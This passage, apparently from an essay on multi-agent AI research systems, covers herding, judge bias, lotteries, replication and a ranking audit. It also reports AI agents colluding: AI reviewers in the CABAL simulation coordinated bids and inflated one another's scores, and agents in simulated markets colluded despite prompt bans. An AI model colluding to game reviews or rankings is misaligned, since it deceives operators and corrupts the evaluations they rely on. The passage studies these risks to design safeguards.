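Counting a correct refutation as a success would help the skeptic get computing time, but it wouldn't stop agents from following a popularity count or correct a judge's bias. Researchers have tested some remedies for those problems on AI agents and others only on people or in simple simulations. A few are only proposals.

Telling agents not to follow the crowd may not be enough to prevent herding. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment in simulated markets where enforced rules cut severe collusion among AI agents from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, while a ban written into the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. Herding is a different problem from collusion, but the result is a reason to change what agents can see and what the system rewards.

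### Independent scores and hidden counts

A system can collect every judge's score before any judge sees another's, as Research City does with its three judges. However, this stops a judge from learning about a real error that another judge has noticed. A second round of scoring can let judges learn from each other, but the system has to keep the first scores so that an operator can see who changed position and why.

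Several of the earlier experiments on AI agents support having agents score before they see others' scores. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, seeing others' work made models give up right answers. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, it made reviewers more alike but no more accurate. Chen and colleagues' groups produced more varied ideas when they wrote them down before talking. None of these experiments tracked a ranking over many rounds, so the long-term benefit is unknown.

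Hiding popularity counts has been tested most directly. In Chupilkin's experiment, communities without counts spread their choices over more papers, and the randomised boost confirmed that the counts themselves changed what agents selected. Hiding the counts isn't enough if the search tool still sorts by popularity, because in CiteAgent the order of results mattered more than the visible counts. Hiding them also deprives agents of useful information when earlier choices rest on different evidence, and makes it harder for agents to settle on common references.

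Delaying the display of counts is a compromise that nobody seems to have tested on AI agents. Suppose half of all agents would choose a paper without seeing the counts. After ten agents have decided, chance typically puts the paper's selection rate about 16 percentage points too high or too low. After 100, the typical error is about 5 points. A delay therefore removes much of the early luck, but not any preference that the agents share. A system could also permanently hide the counts from some agents and show the others counts of only those agents' choices, so that the displayed counts never include choices they influenced.

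### Judges from several model families

A mixed panel of judges reduces any bias that belongs to one model family. It does little about a bias that most models share. If the judges' biases are equally large and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $m$ judges multiplies the typical bias by

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}.$$

Alemohammad and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.65 between models' preferences about which papers to cite. If judges' biases were that similar, a panel of judges from four model families would reduce the typical bias by only 14 per cent, and even an unlimited number of families would reduce it by 19 per cent.

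Adding a family can also mean adding a weaker judge. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) tested how well several judges could identify which half of 20 conference papers was closest to the acceptance line, as defined by human decisions and scores. GPT-5 identified about 80 per cent of that half and DeepSeek-V3 about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Judges also use different scales, as Agents4Science found, so a panel should combine ranks or adjusted scores rather than raw ones.

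Researchers have used judges from other model families to check rankings, including Co-Scientist's. They haven't shown that a mixed panel keeps a pool of ideas more varied over many rounds.

### More matches for newcomers

Co-Scientist gives new hypotheses priority in matchmaking, but an early run of losses can still leave a good one near the bottom of the ranking. It would help to require a minimum number of matches before a rating has any consequences. A hypothesis that wins 60 per cent of its matches has a 35 per cent chance of a losing record after three matches, and a 17 per cent chance after ten.

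A ranking system can also use TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate to choose who plays next. It is sensible to order the public table by the cautious bound, $\mu - 3\sigma$, but matches could go first to the items with the highest $\mu + \sigma$. A newcomer with the standard settings would have a $\mu + \sigma$ of 33.3, compared with 26.5 for a well-tested average item, so it would be near the front of the queue for matches even though it would start at the bottom of the table.

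Many newcomers are bad, and testing them takes matches away from the leading ideas. Epstein and colleagues' main test gives some idea of how many matches are worthwhile. They had GPT-5 mini compare 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers in random pairs. The chance that an accepted paper ranked above a rejected one was 0.652 after five matches per paper, 0.686 after ten, 0.701 after twenty and 0.708 after forty. Most of the useful information came from the early matches, at least with this judge.

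Epstein and colleagues wanted to use such rankings to give extra human reviews to borderline papers, where one more opinion is most likely to change the decision. Of the 30 per cent of papers that the AI ranking placed nearest the acceptance line, 41 per cent were also among the 30 per cent nearest the line in the human ranking, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. The expected gain was small. For a conference with 30,000 submissions, they estimate that targeting the extra reviews this way would improve about 24 more decisions than giving them to random papers. They based this estimate on past reviews and didn't assign any extra ones. No published experiment seems to have tested whether extra matches help good newcomers rise in a tournament among AI agents.

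### A budget for neglected topics

An operator can measure how crowded each topic is, for example with Zampa's literature support score, and reserve a share of the computing budget for the least crowded ones. Proposals on those topics should compete only with one another. If they also had to compete with proposals on familiar topics, a judge that prefers familiar topics might leave the reserved share unused.

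Some topics are neglected because they are unpromising, so part of the reserved budget will be wasted. Agents could also make an ordinary idea look unusual by describing it in strange terms. In the closest test on AI systems, a sampler by Artiles and colleagues produced more varied ideas without a loss of quality, though the expert comparison was very small. It shows that a system can find unusual ideas worth considering, but nobody has tested whether a reserved budget leads to better discoveries. Chupilkin proposes a milder version, in which recommendations point agents to underexplored papers.

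### A lottery near the funding line

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a two-stage lottery for American biomedical grants. Reviewers would remove the weak applications, and a random draw would then choose among the rest. If there was money for 10 per cent of applications, the draw might include the best 20 to 30 per cent. Each person could enter one application per draw, and those who lost could enter again four months later.

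Their main argument for a lottery is that reviewers can recognise bad proposals but can't rank the good ones. They had found that, among grants scoring in the top 20 per cent, the scores predicted later productivity barely better than chance. AI judges may have the same weakness, since the ranking in Epstein and colleagues' test was better at picking out top papers than at separating those near the cutoff. A lottery also stops a reviewer's small preference for a famous applicant from deciding a close case.

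A narrow lottery band corrects early luck slowly, as the two-lab example shows. Suppose lab A wins the first grant. If track records decide every later grant, A's expected share of all successes stays at 67 per cent. If a fair draw decides one grant in ten, that share falls to about 59 per cent by the time the labs have 1,000 successes between them. If a draw decides half the grants, it falls to 51 per cent.

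Evidence from real funding lotteries comes from human applicants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a trial that began in 2022. Reviewers check applications for small grants against a quality threshold, about 60 per cent pass, and a random draw picks the winners from those. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent, but their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 per cent, so most of the change may come from who applied. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it did not yet know how the funded research had turned out.

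Applications to the academy rose by about 70 per cent. Such a rise would be a bigger problem with agents, which can write proposals with almost no effort. Fang and Casadevall's limit of one application per person would have to apply to operators, since one operator can create many agents. Another option is to draw lots first and review only the winners. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, an observational study of a German scheme, also found lower estimated costs. However, a lottery without an initial check can discard excellent proposals unread. Applicants might also put less work into their ideas, a concern that *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* raises about lotteries in general.

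Asaria and colleagues haven't reported a test of Research City's lottery, and they leave open how wide the band should be.

### Credit for replications and negative results

A replication can end a cascade because it adds new evidence instead of another vote. In the earlier cascade example, the choices of 100 agents supported paper A by odds of only about 3 to 1. If an independent replication of A's main claim gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a failed one shifts the odds to about 3 to 1 against A.

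To make this work attractive, a system has to pay for the quality of the test rather than its outcome, as Research City's grants do. Its labs have published several negative results. One lab found that widening a model late in training left it unusable. Another reported that its two remedies for a demographic bias had failed. A third published a measurement that contradicted the numerical prediction in its own proposal. These examples show that agents will report failures under such rules, but there is no comparison group to show whether the rules were the reason.

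Replication uses computing time that could go to new work. A copy of the original agent might repeat the original mistake, so a more convincing check would use new code, new data, and preferably a different model.

### Slower communication

Designers can also limit how quickly results spread. The usual argument for this comes from a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied to science in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model and tests how far its result extends.

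In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one that works for 50.1 per cent. They don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes whichever drug currently seems better, then updates their belief about the new drug using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. The old drug's success rate is already known, so doctors learn something useful only when someone tries the new one. If everyone returns to the old drug, the group stops learning and never corrects its mistake.

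Zollman compared networks of doctors in which everyone shared results with rings in which each doctor heard from only two others. Doctors in the ring took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. To see why, suppose three labs are undecided about a new method that is in fact better, and each lab's first results make it look worse 40 per cent of the time. If the labs pool equally large sets of results, the combined data are misleading only about 33 per cent of the time, but then all three labs give up at once. If they work separately, the chance that all three give up is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. The labs still need some contact later, because a lab that has given up learns nothing more about the method by itself.

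David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with a different model. Their agents search for a good combination of many choices that affect one another. Each agent copies a neighbour's solution if it is better than its own, and otherwise tries a small change to its own. Well-connected groups improve faster at first, then get stuck because everyone has copied the same fairly good solution. Sparse networks improve more slowly but often end up with a better solution. The problem in this model is copying too early, rather than misleading data as in Zollman's.

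Rosenstock and colleagues tested Zollman's result by varying the new option's success rate from 50.1 to 70 per cent, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the network size from 4 to 100. Sparse networks helped only when there were few researchers, little data per round and a very small difference between the options. Otherwise they just slowed learning. A large population of agents running cheap experiments probably wouldn't benefit from a sparse network, but a few labs testing tiny improvements in expensive training runs might.

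Reluctance to change one's mind and errors in passing on solutions can also preserve variety for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that this is why these and many other mechanisms help groups solve problems. Combining such mechanisms can preserve variety for too long. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn agents in sparse networks often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

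*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the connections within 16-person groups solving a problem. Dense clusters led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. A research system might therefore share data immediately and hold back conclusions and rankings. In a related design, Research City holds periodic conferences, which give labs time to work before they read one another's papers, but its designers haven't tested different intervals between them.

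The evidence on separating AI agents is mixed. Splitting agents into subgroups preserved disagreement in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but in ASCollab and AgentRxiv, agents did better when they could see one another's work.

### Mavericks and followers

Research City makes some principal investigators mavericks and others followers. The terms come from a 2009 simulation by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches and height represents scientific value. Followers move towards good approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them. All-maverick populations made the most progress, and adding a few mavericks to a group of followers also helped.

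Two papers from 2015 disputed the conclusions drawn from this. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that seeking novelty isn't always the best strategy, and that errors in the original analysis undermined its case for dividing the work. Johanna Thoma objected to the assumptions about how scientists move. In Thoma's own model, a mix of explorers and followers did best, as long as scientists could change direction easily enough and knew enough about one another's work. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017), Pöyhönen extended the original landscape model and found that diversity helped only with sufficiently difficult problems.

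These results suggest that mavericks need to know what others have already tried. A system could show agents a map of existing work, like the list that made Claude's ideas more varied, without showing which parts are popular. The results don't establish the right ratio of mavericks to followers.

### What changes when the researchers are copies

Zollman's agents begin with different beliefs, and sparse communication keeps those beliefs different for long enough to be useful. But copies of one model begin with nearly the same beliefs. If they all think the old method is better, none will try the new one, however the operator connects them. The example with three labs also assumes that each lab has its own data. If three copies analyse the same data set in the same way, misleading data will make them all give up, and the chance that all three give up is 40 per cent whether they communicate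 or not.

A hundred copies of an agent given the same instruction to be mavericks may all choose the same unconventional idea. Giving the copies different personas, separate data or a list of ideas that others have taken can create some of the variety that human groups already have.

Another advantage of copies is that an operator can assign some of them to keep testing an unpopular option, whereas the scientists in these models work on whatever looks best to them at the moment. In related models, a small fixed share of extreme optimists about untested options is enough to keep the group from abandoning the best option. I expect such assignments to be more reliable than a sparse network when all the agents run on one model, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

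### Collusion

Any visible reputation gives agents something to gain by colluding. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference where small rings of AI reviewers bid to review one another's papers. Coordinated bids raised the share of targeted papers that reached a friendly reviewer from under 30 to over 70 per cent, and those reviewers scored the papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did. The researchers had told the agents to collude, so the simulation measures the damage collusion could do but not how likely it is.

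### An audit of a working system

An operator can measure herding and entrenched rank directly, using a copy of the system:

1. Freeze a pool of items and run the tournament several times with different match orders. Report how much the top of the ranking changes.
2. Give a few randomly chosen items extra starting points, and repeat the run with the extra points on other items. Measure how much more attention the same items get when they have the head start, without counting the head start itself.
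3. Run the same process with no ranking information at all.
4. Track the Gini coefficient and the number of topics covered in every version.
5. Test the top items and a random sample of the rest against something the judge didn't produce, such as a laboratory experiment.

Suppose a pool contains 40 hypotheses on 12 topics, and five tournament runs each produce a top eight. Any two of these lists share five hypotheses on average. Random lists would share 8 × 8/40 = 1.6, so the agreement beyond chance is (5 − 1.6)/(8 − 1.6), or 0.53. The judge clearly favors some hypotheses consistently, but luck decides several of the eight places.

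The operator then lets agents choose which hypotheses to develop, in three versions of the system. The figures here are invented:

| | Ratings shown, best first | Ratings hidden, best first | Ratings hidden, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in selection rate from a 100-point head start | 20 points | 14 points | 1 point |
| Gini coefficient of selections | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Topics covered, out of 12 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

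The ratings can't affect anything in the last version, so its 1-point gain is noise. Sorting accounts for most of the 20 points, and the agents' reaction to visible ratings accounts for about 6. Hiding the ratings would therefore help less than changing the sort order. The remaining Gini of 0.40 comes from the agents' own preferences and from chance. If agents make fewer choices in one version, the operator should also compare equal numbers of choices, because fewer choices usually cover fewer topics.

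The number of runs matters more than the number of items, since choices within a run influence one another. Chupilkin used ten pairs of communities to measure the effect of a head start, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With the same variation between pairs, four pairs would give a margin of about 10 points, too wide to detect the 6-point reaction in this example. Repeating the tournament itself can be cheap. Epstein and colleagues paid about $120 for 20,000 comparisons of papers, so five runs of that size would cost about $600.

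The outside test is usually the expensive part, but a small one gives weak evidence. Suppose 5 of the top 8 hypotheses succeed in the laboratory, compared with 3 of 8 chosen at random from the rest of the pool. Given eight successes in total, a worthless ranking would do at least this well about 31 per cent of the time. A result of 31 out of 50 against 19 out of 50 would be much stronger evidence, because a worthless ranking would do that well only about 1 per cent of the time. If a ranking stayed stable across runs but failed a test of that size, the judge would probably have a consistent bias, which more matches wouldn't fix.
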